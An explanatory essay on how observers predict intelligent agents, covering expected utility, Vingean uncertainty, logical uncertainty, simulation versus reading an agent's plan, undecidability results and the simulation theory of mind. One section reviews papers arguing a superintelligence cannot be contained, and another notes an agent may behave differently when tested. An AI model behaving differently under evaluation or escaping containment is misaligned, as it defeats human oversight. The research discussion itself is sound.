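# Predicting the behaviour of intelligent agents from their goals

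## What predicting an agent involves

An agent is a system that selects actions according to how well they serve a goal. Predicting an agent means saying in advance what it will do or what outcome it will bring about. People and chess programs are agents. A thermostat is a very limited one, since its only goal is a set temperature and all it can do is turn a switch on or off. The observer is whoever makes the prediction, and may be a person, a program or another agent. Philosophers of mind, psychologists, game theorists and logicians have all studied how to predict agents, as have researchers in agent foundations, a small field that works on the mathematics of idealised agents.

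Observers rarely have a full description of an agent. More often, they have some idea of what it wants. They can predict its behaviour by simulation, which means running the agent, a copy or a stand-in step by step and observing what it does. They can also predict it by understanding, which means inferring the behaviour from the agent's goals, beliefs, competence or design without running anything. The two methods need different information and fail under different conditions, and these differences matter most when the agent is more capable than the observer.

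### Goals, beliefs and choice

Someone going for a long walk wants to stay dry and would also like her hands free, but these goals alone don't determine whether she takes an umbrella. Decision theorists replace loose everyday goals with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. These preferences need not be selfish, since an agent may give the highest number to somebody else staying dry.

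The walker's choice also depends on what she thinks is true. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, distinguishes an agent's world model from its belief. The world model is the agent's general account of which observations each state of the world tends to produce and how actions change that state. The belief is a probability distribution over the states the world might be in right now, which the agent revises after each observation. Either can be wrong. In Levine's example, a pizza drone's map labels a highway as the delivery address, so the drone sets the pizza down in traffic. An observer who knew the drone's goal and the real streets, but not the drone's map, would have wrongly predicted a delivery to the customer's door.

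A policy is the rule that maps an agent's situation to its action. In Levine's notation it is $\pi(a \mid h)$, the probability of action $a$ after the history $h$ of everything the agent has seen and done. A policy need not include a goal (it could be a huge lookup table), and an observer who had the policy and the history could read off the next action, or the probability of each possible action. Goals matter to prediction because usually nobody has the policy.

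Expected-utility theory is the standard bridge from goals and beliefs to a choice. The agent picks the action

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o),$$

where $o$ ranges over the possible outcomes, $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent takes action $a$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. For each action one multiplies every outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the products; the action with the largest total wins. The probabilities are usually the agent's own degrees of belief. Decision theorists disagree about how to read $P(o \mid a)$ when the act is itself evidence about things the agent cannot influence, but for a walker whose umbrella has nothing to do with the weather the rival readings agree.

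Predicting a choice under uncertainty can require knowing how much an agent prefers one outcome to another, as well as the order in which she ranks them. In the umbrella example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker gives rain a probability of 0.6. She assigns utility 5 to being dry but encumbered, 0 to being wet and 10 to being dry with free hands. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it. If the utilities were 4, 2 and 8 instead, she would rank the outcomes in the same order, but taking the umbrella would be worth 4 and leaving it 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she would leave it. (Multiplying all the utilities by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them all, would not change her choice.) An observer also needs to know how likely she thinks rain is.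 With the original utilities, she takes the umbrella only if she thinks rain is more likely than not.

An agent that acts many times assigns utilities to trajectories, which are complete records of every state, observation and action up to the end. It chooses the policy with the highest expected utility.

The classical reason to expect an agent to maximise expected utility is a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern about preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. It assumes that the agent can compare any two lotteries, that its preferences do not run in a circle, that they do not jump abruptly when probabilities change slightly, and that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change their order. If these assumptions hold, some utility function exists whose expected value ranks the lotteries exactly as the agent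 does. The agent then chooses as if it were maximising that expected value, though it need not represent any utilities internally. Real people do not always choose this way. According to the encyclopedia's entry, the theory makes faulty predictions about many real-life choices and is defensible chiefly as an account of how people ought to decide. For an observer, the formula is a first approximation, and its usefulness depends on how closely the agent follows it.

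### Actions, courses of action and outcomes

Predicting an agent can mean predicting its next action, its whole course of action, or the final outcome. An observer who predicts one of these well can still predict the others very poorly.

In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, gives the example of a chess match between Garry Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky cannot predict Kasparov's moves, but he believes that Kasparov is the better player. He takes this to mean that he expects the game to end in a winning position for Kasparov, rather than a draw or a win for Mr. G. There are so many winning positions that he can infer almost nothing about where any piece will stand. His belief still rules out many other final positions, and a single loss by Kasparov would count against it.

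In the essay's other example, a friend drives a visitor to the airport in a city the visitor does not know. The visitor cannot predict which way the car will go at any junction, let alone the whole sequence of turns. But he is confident that they will reach the airport, and he relies on the ride to catch his flight.

Courses of action are the hardest of the three to predict, because errors accumulate. An observer who predicted each turn correctly nine times in ten, with independent mistakes, would get a whole route of ten turns right only about 35% of the time. A wrong prediction about a turn need not weaken the prediction of the destination. If the friend turns left where the visitor expected right, the visitor can still expect to reach the same place, since the friend presumably had a reason. Which forecast matters depends on who is asking. The passenger cares about getting to the airport,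 while a pedestrian stepping off the kerb cares only about the next turn. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* gives a name to the state of a passenger who is unsure what a cleverer agent will do but confident of the result.

### Simulation and understanding

Yudkowsky compares the drive to the airport with two more ordinary predictions. To forecast the solar system precisely, including the planets' pulls on one another, an astronomer has to model all the major bodies and move the model forward step by step. A coin that starts at heads and turns over once a minute is easier to predict. After a hundred minutes it shows heads, because a hundred is even, and we can work this out without picturing each flip. This is a closed-form solution, a rule that gives the state at any time with the same amount of work, however distant the time is. The rule also gives the intermediate states, such as tails at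 minute 37.

Unlike both of these, the airport forecast predicts the end of the process but none of the steps on the way. It does not depend on the starting point, since the visitor would be just as confident if the friend lived on the other side of town. It does depend on the friend wanting him to catch the flight, planning well enough to drive there, and knowing the city well enough to find the way. The visitor does not need to know the city himself, only the very abstract fact that the friend's knowledge of it is accurate.

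Some readers of *Belief in Intelligence* doubted that predicting an outcome without predicting the steps towards it is special to intelligent agents. One commenter pointed out that nobody can calculate a pinball's path off the bumpers, yet everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom, and asked whether that makes gravity intelligent. Another replied that if the hole were raised, the ball would come to rest somewhere else, because it was only rolling downhill. A driver who finds a road closed, by contrast, takes another road to the same destination, so a passenger can correctly predict where they will arrive without knowing about the closure.

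A different objection came from control theory. If a thermostat is set to 20°C, one can predict the room's temperature indefinitely but not when the heating will switch on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. On this view the airport case is not strange, because a system that picks its actions to produce a result will have predictable results and unpredictable actions. That seems right, and it makes the case less mysterious while leaving the method intact. But the prediction also depends on the thermostat's competence. If its output were wired to an air conditioner instead of the heater, as Levine imagines, every fall in temperature would bring on more cooling, and the room would keep getting colder. Anyone predicting a result from a goal has to know the range of circumstances in which the agent can still reach it.

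Simulation comes in two forms. If the agent is a program and the observer has its code, she can run the code, or a copy of it, on the input the agent is about to face. This requires enough computing time, but she doesn't need to know what the program is for. Some of the programs that game theorists study simulate an opponent this way before choosing their own move. A person has no code to run, so the observer can instead imagine herself in that person's position and note what she would decide. This is mental simulation, which relies on the two minds working alike. Its predictions can be no better than the observer's own thinking. Yudkowsky's attempt to guess Kasparov's move is close to mental simulation. He can only look for the best move he can find himself, so he makes the same guess for Kasparov as for Mr. G, although he is sure that one of them is stronger.

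Understanding also has two main sources. One is the agent's goal together with its competence, as in the drive to the airport. Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which treats a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, relies on this source. The other is the agent's design. Arbital gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov. Its programmers could not have said which move it would make, but they knew without watching it play that it would steer towards winning positions, because they had built the search it used to compare positions.

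The boundary between the methods is slightly blurred. Suppose an agent chooses by calculating expected utilities, and an observer predicts its choice by doing the same calculation with the agent's probabilities and utilities. She started from the agent's goals, but she is running a stand-in for it. The airport passenger concludes only that a competent driver's calculation will favour some route that ends at the airport, without doing the calculation himself.

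### Logical omniscience

An agent's utility function, its probabilities and the actions open to it determine which action maximises its expected utility, unless several tie. An observer who knows all three may still have no idea which action that is, because she lacks logical omniscience, the idealised ability to know every logical consequence of one's beliefs.

Formal theories of knowledge tend to have the unintended consequence that agents know everything that follows logically from what they know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* gives the condition that an agent who knows all the formulas in a set Γ also knows any formula A that follows logically from Γ. Such an agent knows every theorem of logic, because theorems follow from the empty set. Jaakko Hintikka, one of the founders of epistemic logic, recognised in 1962 that a person may know that p and fail to see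 that p entails q, particularly when the two statements are complicated.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a computer running a known program that works out whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is odd or even and outputs the answer. An observer who has read the program and knows what π is can tell from the design that the output will be "odd" or "even", but she cannot tell which. Enough thought would give her the digit, whereas no amount of thought would tell her how an unseen coin toss landed. The paper calls uncertainty about the digit logical and uncertainty about the coin empirical.

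Ordinary probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty. Suppose a calculation would show that a certain digit is 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is 7, because any statement implies a mathematical truth. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Somebody who has not done the calculation would sensibly give the digit a one in ten chance of being 7, but this violates the laws of probability.

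Real observers cannot work out everything that follows from what they know, however hard they try. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast two kinds of agent. One plays a video game and can hold the entire game in his head, so he can be unsure only of which game he is playing. The other is part of the world she reasons about and much smaller than it. She might know the true physics and the initial conditions and still be able to infer their consequences only very roughly. An observer of another agent is in her position, and often has the added difficulty of modelling something as large as the observer's own mind.

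Some consequences are still easy to derive. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) notes that someone who knows that grass is green also knows that it is not pink, but does not automatically know whatever follows by difficult mathematics. The airport forecast is one of the easy cases, because "we will arrive" follows quickly from "she wants to get me there, she can drive and she knows the city". If we add a complete street map and the state of the traffic, the exact sequence of turns may follow as well, but only after a long calculation.

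The agent also has limited computing power. Levine considers it a serious drawback that the expected-utility picture assumes unlimited computing power, enough to update every probability exactly and search an exponentially large space of trajectories. A logically omniscient observer who knew only the rules of chess and that Mr. G wants to win would predict a perfect move. That prediction would often be wrong, because Mr. G can't find the perfect move himself.

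## Running the agent or a copy of it

An observer with a working copy of Mr. G's mind could predict his next move without knowing anything about good chess. She could show the copy the position and wait for its move, and it would make the same mistakes as Mr. G. To predict more than one move, she would also need something to supply his opponent's moves.

### How a simulation works

To predict several actions in a row, an observer needs the agent's policy, a starting state that includes the agent's memory, and a world model. The observer uses the world model to predict how each action changes the surroundings, because the agent's next action depends on that change. The agent may have a different world model, or none.

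The observer gives the starting state to the policy and reads off an action. She then gives the state and the action to the world model, which returns the next state, and she passes that state back to the policy. If $M$ is the world model and a hat marks a predicted quantity, each round consists of

$$\hat{a}_t = \pi(\hat{s}_t), \qquad \hat{s}_{t+1} = M(\hat{s}_t, \hat{a}_t).$$

The resulting list of states and actions is called a rollout. It contains the next action, the full sequence of actions and the state the agent ends up in, so the observer can use it for any of the three kinds of prediction. If chance affects the policy or the surroundings, each rollout shows only one possible future, and she has to run the simulation many times. If a simulated car turns left in 70 of 100 runs, she would estimate the probability of a left turn at about 70%.

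Errors accumulate because the simulation runs on its own output. *False Prophets* (2026), a paper on the security of world models, describes how each predicted observation joins the history from which the model predicts the next one. Suppose the world model places a parked van half a metre too far into the road. The simulated car stops behind the van, while the real car drives past it. Even if the model makes no further mistakes, the rest of the simulated drive will differ from the real one. As with the turns on the drive to the airport, the risk grows with each step. If each step has a 2% chance of such an error, the rollout is about 90% likely to be right after five steps, but only 36% after fifty. Some errors are less serious. If the model puts the car slightly too far to the left, the simulated driver may steer back to the middle of the lane, and the two drives will converge again.

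Even an accurate run covers only one starting condition. Simulating the car at a junction in dry weather doesn't show what it will do there in the rain. A run also doesn't show why the agent acted as it did. If the simulated car turns left, the observer doesn't know whether it is avoiding traffic or always turns left there, so she has to run it again to predict what it would do in lighter traffic. And a run can mislead her if the agent behaves differently when it is being tested.

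### Simulating an agent and reading its plan

*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compares simulating an agent with reading the plan it has already made, both of which use access to the agent's internals. It uses Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

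The researchers trained four agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Two, MuZero and Thinker, plan explicitly by trying out moves in a learned world model before they act. MuZero does this with a hand-designed search procedure, while Thinker learns how to use the model. The third, DRC, has no world model but behaves as if it were planning, for example by playing better when it has more computing time. The fourth, IMPALA, has no world model and shows no sign of planning.

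A separate neural network, the predictor, forecast each agent's next five actions. A forecast counted as correct only if all five actions were right. In a second task, the predictor predicted whether the agent would step on a particular tile within five moves. The researchers had chosen this tile at random and painted it blue, which did not affect the game. They trained the predictors on up to 50,000 recorded moves and tested them on another 10,000.

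The predictor correctly forecast MuZero's next five actions 40% of the time when it saw only the current position and MuZero's current action. Its accuracy rose to 87% when it could also see MuZero's plan, which was the line of play that MuZero's search had visited most often. MuZero does not always follow this plan, because it searches again before every move. Access to Thinker's planning led to a similar improvement.

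DRC and IMPALA have no explicit plans, so the predictor received the activity of their artificial neurons instead. This moderately improved its forecasts of their actions but did not help it predict visits to the blue tile. Chung and colleagues suggest that these agents may not represent the tile at all, because it has no effect on their reward.

To test simulation, the researchers trained a world model alongside DRC and another alongside IMPALA. They ran each agent in its world model for five steps and gave the rollout to the predictor. The forecasts were even better than those based on the plans of MuZero and Thinker, for both actions and the blue tile. The world models were so close to the real game that the agents behaved almost identically in both.

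The researchers then made the world models worse in three ways. They made the model much smaller; replaced a quarter of the agent's actions with doing nothing, which introduced randomness the model could not represent; or displayed the player's character up to one step from its true position. In all three settings, action forecasts generally lost less accuracy when the predictor used plans than when it used simulations. For forecasts about the blue tile, neither method was consistently better.

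Chung and colleagues attribute the difference to what each method needs from the model. MuZero can plan well as long as its model correctly predicts which moves lead to high rewards, even if it gets the details of the board wrong. A simulated agent, however, has to respond to the board the model predicts. In the small model's predictions, a box moved through a wall, and the character disappeared when its position was uncertain. An agent that has never seen such boards in training may act differently in the simulation than in the game.

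An important weakness of the comparison is that the researchers read plans from MuZero and Thinker but simulated DRC and IMPALA, so some of the difference may come from the agents rather than the methods. They did not simulate the planners because an agent that looks five moves ahead must do so again at every step of the simulation, which would require the world model to stay accurate for ten moves instead of five. The study also covered only one game and predicted only five moves ahead. Still, it suggests that simulation works very well for predicting a few moves ahead when the environment is easy to model.

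Reading a plan is a form of understanding, since the observer infers what the agent will do from its internal state without running it. But it is not inference from a goal, because the predictor could use MuZero's plan without any information about what the boxes were for. Somebody who knew only that MuZero's goal was to get the boxes onto the targets would have had to solve the puzzle herself, and most likely she would sometimes have found a different solution. In slides about the experiment, Chung and colleagues compare reading an agent's internal state to observing an animal's neural activity, and simulation to putting the animal in an artificial world and watching what it does.

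The 2024 experiment left open whether DRC's neural activity contained a plan or just a convenient description of the board. Later work suggests it contained a plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that DRC agents represent their own future behaviour and its effects on the board, and that they seem to refine these representations step by step. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reverse-engineers much of the mechanism that builds the plan. An observer who knows where in the network to look may therefore be able to read the plans of agents that nobody designed to plan.

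### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Forecasting five moves in Sokoban always takes a limited amount of work. Some questions about programs have no such limit. The best known, called the halting problem, is whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no general procedure can answer it correctly for every program and input.

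If a program stops, an observer simulating it will eventually see it stop, but while it is still running she cannot tell whether it ever will. She may have to wait a long time even for a tiny program. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) mentions a Turing machine (an idealised computer with an unlimited tape for memory) that has only five working states and stops after 47,176,870 steps.

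Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, adapts Turing's proof to decisions. A decider is a program that answers questions with yes or no, or never answers, and all possible deciders can be numbered. Suppose a program $f(d, k)$ always correctly reported what decider number $d$ will answer to question number $k$, or that it will never answer. We could then build a decider that takes any question $k$, runs $f(k, k)$, and answers no if the report is yes, and yes otherwise. This decider is also a program, so it has a number, say $g$. Given question $g$, it runs $f(g, g)$, which predicts its own answer, and then gives a different answer. The predictor is therefore wrong in at least one case, so no program can be a perfect predictor.

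Real agents usually have deadlines. If we treat silence at the deadline as a no, an observer can always find out the decision by running the decider until time is up. Lloyd uses the same construction to show that any method that works for all deciders must take longer on some decisions than the decider itself takes. The proof does not establish his stronger claim that nobody can take a shortcut through a decision-making process. It allows a general method to be quick in most cases, and a specialised method to be quick for one particular agent, such as a chess player who thinks for a long time but always opens with the same move.

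Rice's theorem extends the halting result to almost any question about what programs do. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) states the theorem in terms of properties, which are sets of computable functions. A program has a property if the function it computes belongs to the set. A property is trivial if every computable function has it or none does, and the theorem is that a property is decidable if and only if it is trivial. So if some programs have a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

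The theorem applies only to what a program computes, not to how it works. For example, anyone can check whether a Turing machine has at most 100 states by counting them. Fox stresses that the theorem rules out only a method that works for every program, and doesn't prevent an observer from settling the question for a particular one. If a program prints whether a certain digit of π is odd or even, someone who reads it can be sure that it will never print "maybe", even though no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever print "maybe".

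Alfonseca and colleagues apply these ideas to the question of whether a program will harm people. They take any program and input and build a larger program that first runs the original on that input, isolated from the world, and then does something harmful. The larger program causes harm if and only if the original stops. An algorithm that could always tell whether a program will cause harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument applies to harmless actions, such as ringing a bell.

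*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained: Lessons from Computability Theory* (2021) concludes that nobody could reliably contain a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more capable than any human. It assumes that such an agent could run any program. Computer scientists can already verify some restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, but the paper argues that such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) accepts that no test works for an arbitrary AI system, but argues that engineers could build systems with guarantees from the start. The mathematics seems to support this second view better. A designer can choose a program whose behaviour she can prove things about, and an agent that could run any program need not run the ones that can't be verified. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic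 and Yampolskiy, 2021) concludes that results of this type rule out 100% guarantees of security. A forecast that is right 99% of the time is still possible.

Researchers also disagree about whether intelligence falls under Rice's theorem. Alfonseca and colleagues think it does, and infer that we might not be able to tell whether a machine is superintelligent. Fox objects that intelligence plausibly depends on speed. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, people would have been less inclined to call it intelligent, even if its answers had been the same. Two programs can compute the same function at very different speeds, so a property that depends on speed is outside the theorem's scope. This means that Rice's theorem alone cannot be used to prove that intelligence is undecidable, though it may still be undecidable for other reasons.

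None of these results depends on a program having goals, so they apply to a program that sorts lists as much as to one that plays chess. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) extends Rice's theorem to agents that interact with their surroundings. It treats the whole interaction as a single computation, whose input is the task description and any random numbers, and whose output is the complete history of the interaction. The theorem applies only if the class of agents is varied enough to include the troublesome programs. If every agent had to finish within a thousand steps, for example, it could read only a limited amount of input, and an observer could in principle answer any question about its behaviour by trying every possible input.

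If a deterministic agent has finite memory and lives in a finite, closed world, an observer can learn its entire future by simulating the agent and its world until they either stop or return to an earlier state, after which they repeat forever. In practice this may take far too long, since even 300 bits of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. For real agents, therefore, how long a prediction takes usually matters more than whether it is possible in principle.

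### Computational irreducibility

The coin that turns over once a minute has a closed-form solution, so we can calculate which side will be up at any time without following every flip. The physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed that many systems allow no such shortcut. He calls a system computationally irreducible if predicting its state after a million steps takes about as much work as running it for a million steps.

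Krumm and Müller (2021) write in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* that Wolfram gives examples of computational irreducibility but no exact definition. Zwirn and Delahaye later defined a function $f$ as irreducible if any efficient program that computes $f(n)$ must in effect also compute $f(1), f(2), \ldots, f(n-1)$. Krumm and Müller note that it is unclear how many functions meet this condition.

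Wolfram strongly suspects, but doesn't claim to have shown, that human thought is irreducible and that this is why our wills appear to be free. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord objected that a will can appear free without being free. This is a good objection to Wolfram's account of free will, but it doesn't affect the claim about prediction, which would matter just as much to an observer if nobody had free will.

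Krumm and Müller propose a stronger hypothesis, that for most programs, any universal computer that reproduces their output does so by some form of step-by-step simulation, no matter how much time it has. They imagine a cook named John, who sometimes makes an omelette with maple syrup in memory of his late Canadian wife. A powerful computer scans John and his flat overnight and predicts his breakfast, and they ask whether it must, in some sense, also think about his wife. If they are right, exact prediction by understanding alone is impossible for most programs, and perhaps for John. But they could not prove the hypothesis, or even settle on the right way to formulate it.

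Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, claims to prove that some questions about the future behaviour of any truly autonomous agent are undecidable. To count as autonomous, an agent must have an internal state that its current inputs do not fully determine, generate some of its behaviour from that state, and be able to read from and write to its surroundings. The proof constructs an agent that uses its surroundings as the unlimited tape of a Turing machine and can therefore run any program.

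This shows that some autonomous agents can run any program if their surroundings are large enough, but not that all of them can. Azadi adds the condition that the agent aims to achieve arbitrary goals, which comes close to assuming what the proof is supposed to establish. Without that condition, a heating controller with a clock would arguably count as autonomous, and a lemma in the same paper implies that the behaviour of such a finite machine is decidable. Some agents may well be irreducible, but nobody has shown that having goals makes them so. Whether agents are especially hard to predict therefore remains an open question.

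### Predicting at a coarser level

Even when a system is irreducible, an observer may not need to know everything about it. Israeli and Goldenfeld tested this idea on cellular automata in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. The simplest automata are rows of cells, each black or white. At every step, a rule sets each cell's new colour based on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255. Some produce patterns that look random.

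The researchers grouped neighbouring cells into blocks and replaced each block with a single cell, discarding some of the information. They then looked for a new rule that would correctly predict how these larger cells change. If $C$ is the operation that turns blocks into larger cells, $f_A$ is the original rule and $f_B$ the new one, the requirement is

$$C\big(f_A^{\,T t}\, a(0)\big) = f_B^{\,t}\, C\big(a(0)\big)$$

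for every starting row $a(0)$. The left-hand side runs the original system for $T \cdot t$ steps and then blurs the result. The right-hand side blurs the starting row and then runs the new system for $t$ steps. If the two always agree, an observer who only wants the blurred result can skip the details altogether.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a new rule of this sort for 240 of the 256 automata. One of the 240 is rule 146, which generates complicated, random-looking patterns. They replaced each group of three cells with one larger cell, which was black only if all three were black. The larger cells then followed rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black, so a black stretch loses one cell from each end at every step. We can work out, without running either system, that a stretch of nine black larger cells vanishes after five steps, which correspond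 to fifteen steps of the original system.

But nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. The researchers' best example of a provably irreducible rule was rule 110, which can carry out any computation. They reduced it to rule 0, under which every cell turns white after one step, by tracking only a pattern of five cells that rule 110 never produces. The resulting prediction is correct but almost useless, because it only predicts that this pattern will be absent. They also constructed an irreducible system with a useful coarse description. Each cell has two independent parts, one following rule 110 and the other rule 128, and an observer who ignores the first part can easily predict the second. This proves that irreducible systems can be predictable in an interesting way, although the example is rather artificial.

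The researchers found no simpler description for sixteen rules, including rule 30, and did not know whether the obstacle was limited computing power or something deeper. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld argue that almost all cellular automata have a simpler description at a large enough scale, though that description may leave out what the observer wants to know.

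These results are about rows of cells, so they do not guarantee that any particular agent has a useful coarse description. They do suggest looking for details that never affect what is being predicted, because a coarse prediction works if it leaves out only those. In rule 146, changing a single cell can alter the pattern without limit and still make no difference to the larger cells. The airport passenger relies on something similar when he ignores the route and predicts only the destination.

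## Using one's own mind as a model of another

Human minds work in roughly the same way, so a person can use her own mind as a model of someone else's. According to the simulation theory of everyday psychology, this is how people predict one another. The philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed the theory independently in 1986, and Alvin Goldman developed it in a 1989 article. They were arguing against the theory-theory, a view common since the 1960s, which holds that people predict one another by applying a theory of how minds work.

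### How mental simulation works

*The Mental Simulation Debate* (Davies, 1994) quotes an example in which Gordon predicts his own behaviour. He imagines hearing footsteps from the basement and asks himself what to do. He keeps his real dread of intruders and his other beliefs, such as that the sound would be unlikely without an intruder. His ordinary decision-making then produces a decision, perhaps to phone the police. He takes this as a prediction of what he would do, and does not act on it.

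To predict someone else's behaviour, an observer also has to adjust for the differences between them. If her neighbour keeps a large dog in his basement, she pretends to believe that there is a dog downstairs, and now decides to go back to sleep. On Gordon's account, she decides what to do as the neighbour, with his beliefs and character, rather than asking what she herself would do in his house. She then attributes the decision to him.

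Goldman set out when this will work. The observer's simulation has to start from the same state as the other person's thinking, or a relevantly similar one, and the same kind of process has to drive both. If $\pi_O$ is the observer's own decision-making, and $\hat{b}$ and $\hat{d}$ are her guesses at the agent's beliefs and desires, her prediction is

$$\hat{a} = \pi_O(\hat{b}, \hat{d}).$$

A prediction made this way can be wrong because the predictor guessed the agent's beliefs or desires wrongly, or because the agent makes decisions differently from her. She does not need to know how her own decision-making works, just as someone can use a calculator without understanding its circuits.

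An observer can often predict what another person will do without adjusting for any difference between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* gives the example of two people who have both just heard a tornado siren. In *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World*, Gordon says the observer normally starts by attributing her own outlook to the other person, then corrects it where it leads to wrong predictions. She expects a pedestrian to step round a puddle because she would do so herself. If the puddle is on a running track during a hundred-metre race, she has no general rule for predicting what a runner will do, but she can still weigh her own wish to stay dry against her own wish to win. Her prediction may depend on whether it is only a practice run.

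People can predict some of what others will do without pretending to have their beliefs or desires. In *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, Stich and Nichols (1997) imagine Stich predicting what Nichols will get when he adds 123, 456 and 789. Stich can do the sum himself and predict that Nichols will also get 1,368. Nobody disputes that people sometimes predict each other this way, but theorists disagree about cases in which the observer can't put herself in the other person's situation, such as predicting what Martha will do when she learns that her house has burned down. Simulation theorists claim that in these cases pretend beliefs and desires can drive the observer's decision-making much as real ones would.

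### The theory-theory

According to the theory-theory, someone who predicts the neighbour's reaction applies general knowledge about minds. She knows, for example, that people who think there is an intruder in the house are usually frightened, and that frightened people tend to call for help. Most people could not state all this knowledge, so philosophers call it tacit. Davies compares it to knowledge of grammar, since speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to give the rule it breaks. The knowledge about minds might consist of strict laws, but many theory-theorists would also accept loose rules of thumb.

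Simulation theorists argue that storing all this knowledge would be wasteful. Suppose an observer wants to predict what somebody will do after losing a credit card. Under the rule that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives for such cases, a person will probably act if she believes that something bad will happen unless she does, wants to avoid it, and does not expect acting to cause anything worse. An observer whose own thinking already follows rules like this one does not need a second copy of them for thinking about other people.

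Stich and Nichols (1995), in *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, reply that simulation places its own burden on the brain, which needs a mechanism to supply pretend beliefs and block the resulting action. Goldman answers that people need this mechanism anyway, for instance when a driver plans a route to a restaurant before the group has agreed to go there. Stich and Nichols object that the driver may just be solving a problem about roads, without pretending anything. This argument seems unlikely to settle the matter, since nobody knows how large a burden either arrangement would be for a brain.

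The simulation theory and the theory-theory can also both explain the best-known experiment on how children understand minds. In 1983, Wimmer and Perner showed children a puppet play in which a boy named Maxi puts his chocolate in a box and goes out, and his mother then moves it to a cupboard. The children had to say where Maxi would look for it when he came back. Five-year-olds pointed to the box, but three- to four-year-olds pointed to the cupboard. On the simulation theory, the younger children can't yet pretend to be somebody whose beliefs differ from their own. On the theory-theory, they don't yet know that people can have false beliefs. Davies finds both explanations acceptable.

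### Thinking about thoughts and thinking about things

According to the theory-theory, knowledge about bank rates is separate from knowledge about people's thoughts about bank rates. Someone could therefore, in principle, predict bankers' conclusions well without being able to think about bank rates herself. Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, argues that this is impossible, at least in ordinary cases. To work out what a banker will conclude from a rise in inflation, the observer has to ask what that rise would mean for bank rates.

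Heal compares thinking about other people's thoughts to thinking about possibilities. Somebody who wonders what would follow if it rained uses the same ability as when she judges that it is raining, with some extra sophistication. It would make no sense to credit her with separate theories of actual and possible rain. Heal thinks the ability to think about other people's thoughts is likewise an extension of the ability to think about what those thoughts are about.

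She accepts that people know some generalities, such as that beliefs and desires tend to lead to action, but doubts that they have a theory from which they could derive what a person with particular beliefs and desires will do. What follows from a belief can depend on almost anything else the person knows. Attempts to write general rules for such inferences have run into serious difficulties, including the frame problem, which is roughly the problem of specifying what is relevant to a given change. The theory-theory implies that every child tacitly knows how to solve this problem.

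Heal presents this argument as a sketch, not a proof. It is convincing for predictions about reasoning, since it is hard to see how anyone could follow an argument about inflation without thinking about inflation. It is less convincing for predictions like "a tired child will cry", because the child isn't drawing a conclusion.

### Do the two theories collapse into one?

Davies raised the worry that simulation might be just another way of having a theory. The worry comes from his account of tacit knowledge, in which a person tacitly knows a theory if each of its statements corresponds to a separate element inside her that leads from the same premises to the same conclusions. These elements need not resemble sentences.

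Heal illustrates the problem by imagining an observer who can disconnect her own heart and feed it pretend inputs. To predict how another person's heart will respond to three flights of stairs, she gives hers the corresponding signals and measures the result, say 120 beats a minute. The size of her heart and the resilience of its muscle each affect a group of her predictions, as an axiom would in an explicit theory of hearts. By the definition above, she has a tacit theory of hearts simply because she has a heart she can test in this way. If mental simulation works like this, having a mind is enough to give someone a tacit theory of minds.

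Davies suggests that the answer depends on what the observer imagines. If she imagines that it is raining, and not "I believe that it is raining", she is thinking about the weather and using no psychology. Heal replies that the process still begins with a thought about what the other person believes and ends with a thought about what he will do. In 1992 Stich and Nichols proposed instead that information counts as a theory only if the brain stores it outside the system that makes the person's own decisions. This definition does distinguish the two theories. But it implies that somebody who carried a spare mind to experiment on would have a theory, while somebody who used her own mind would not, and Heal doubts that this difference has much philosophical interest.

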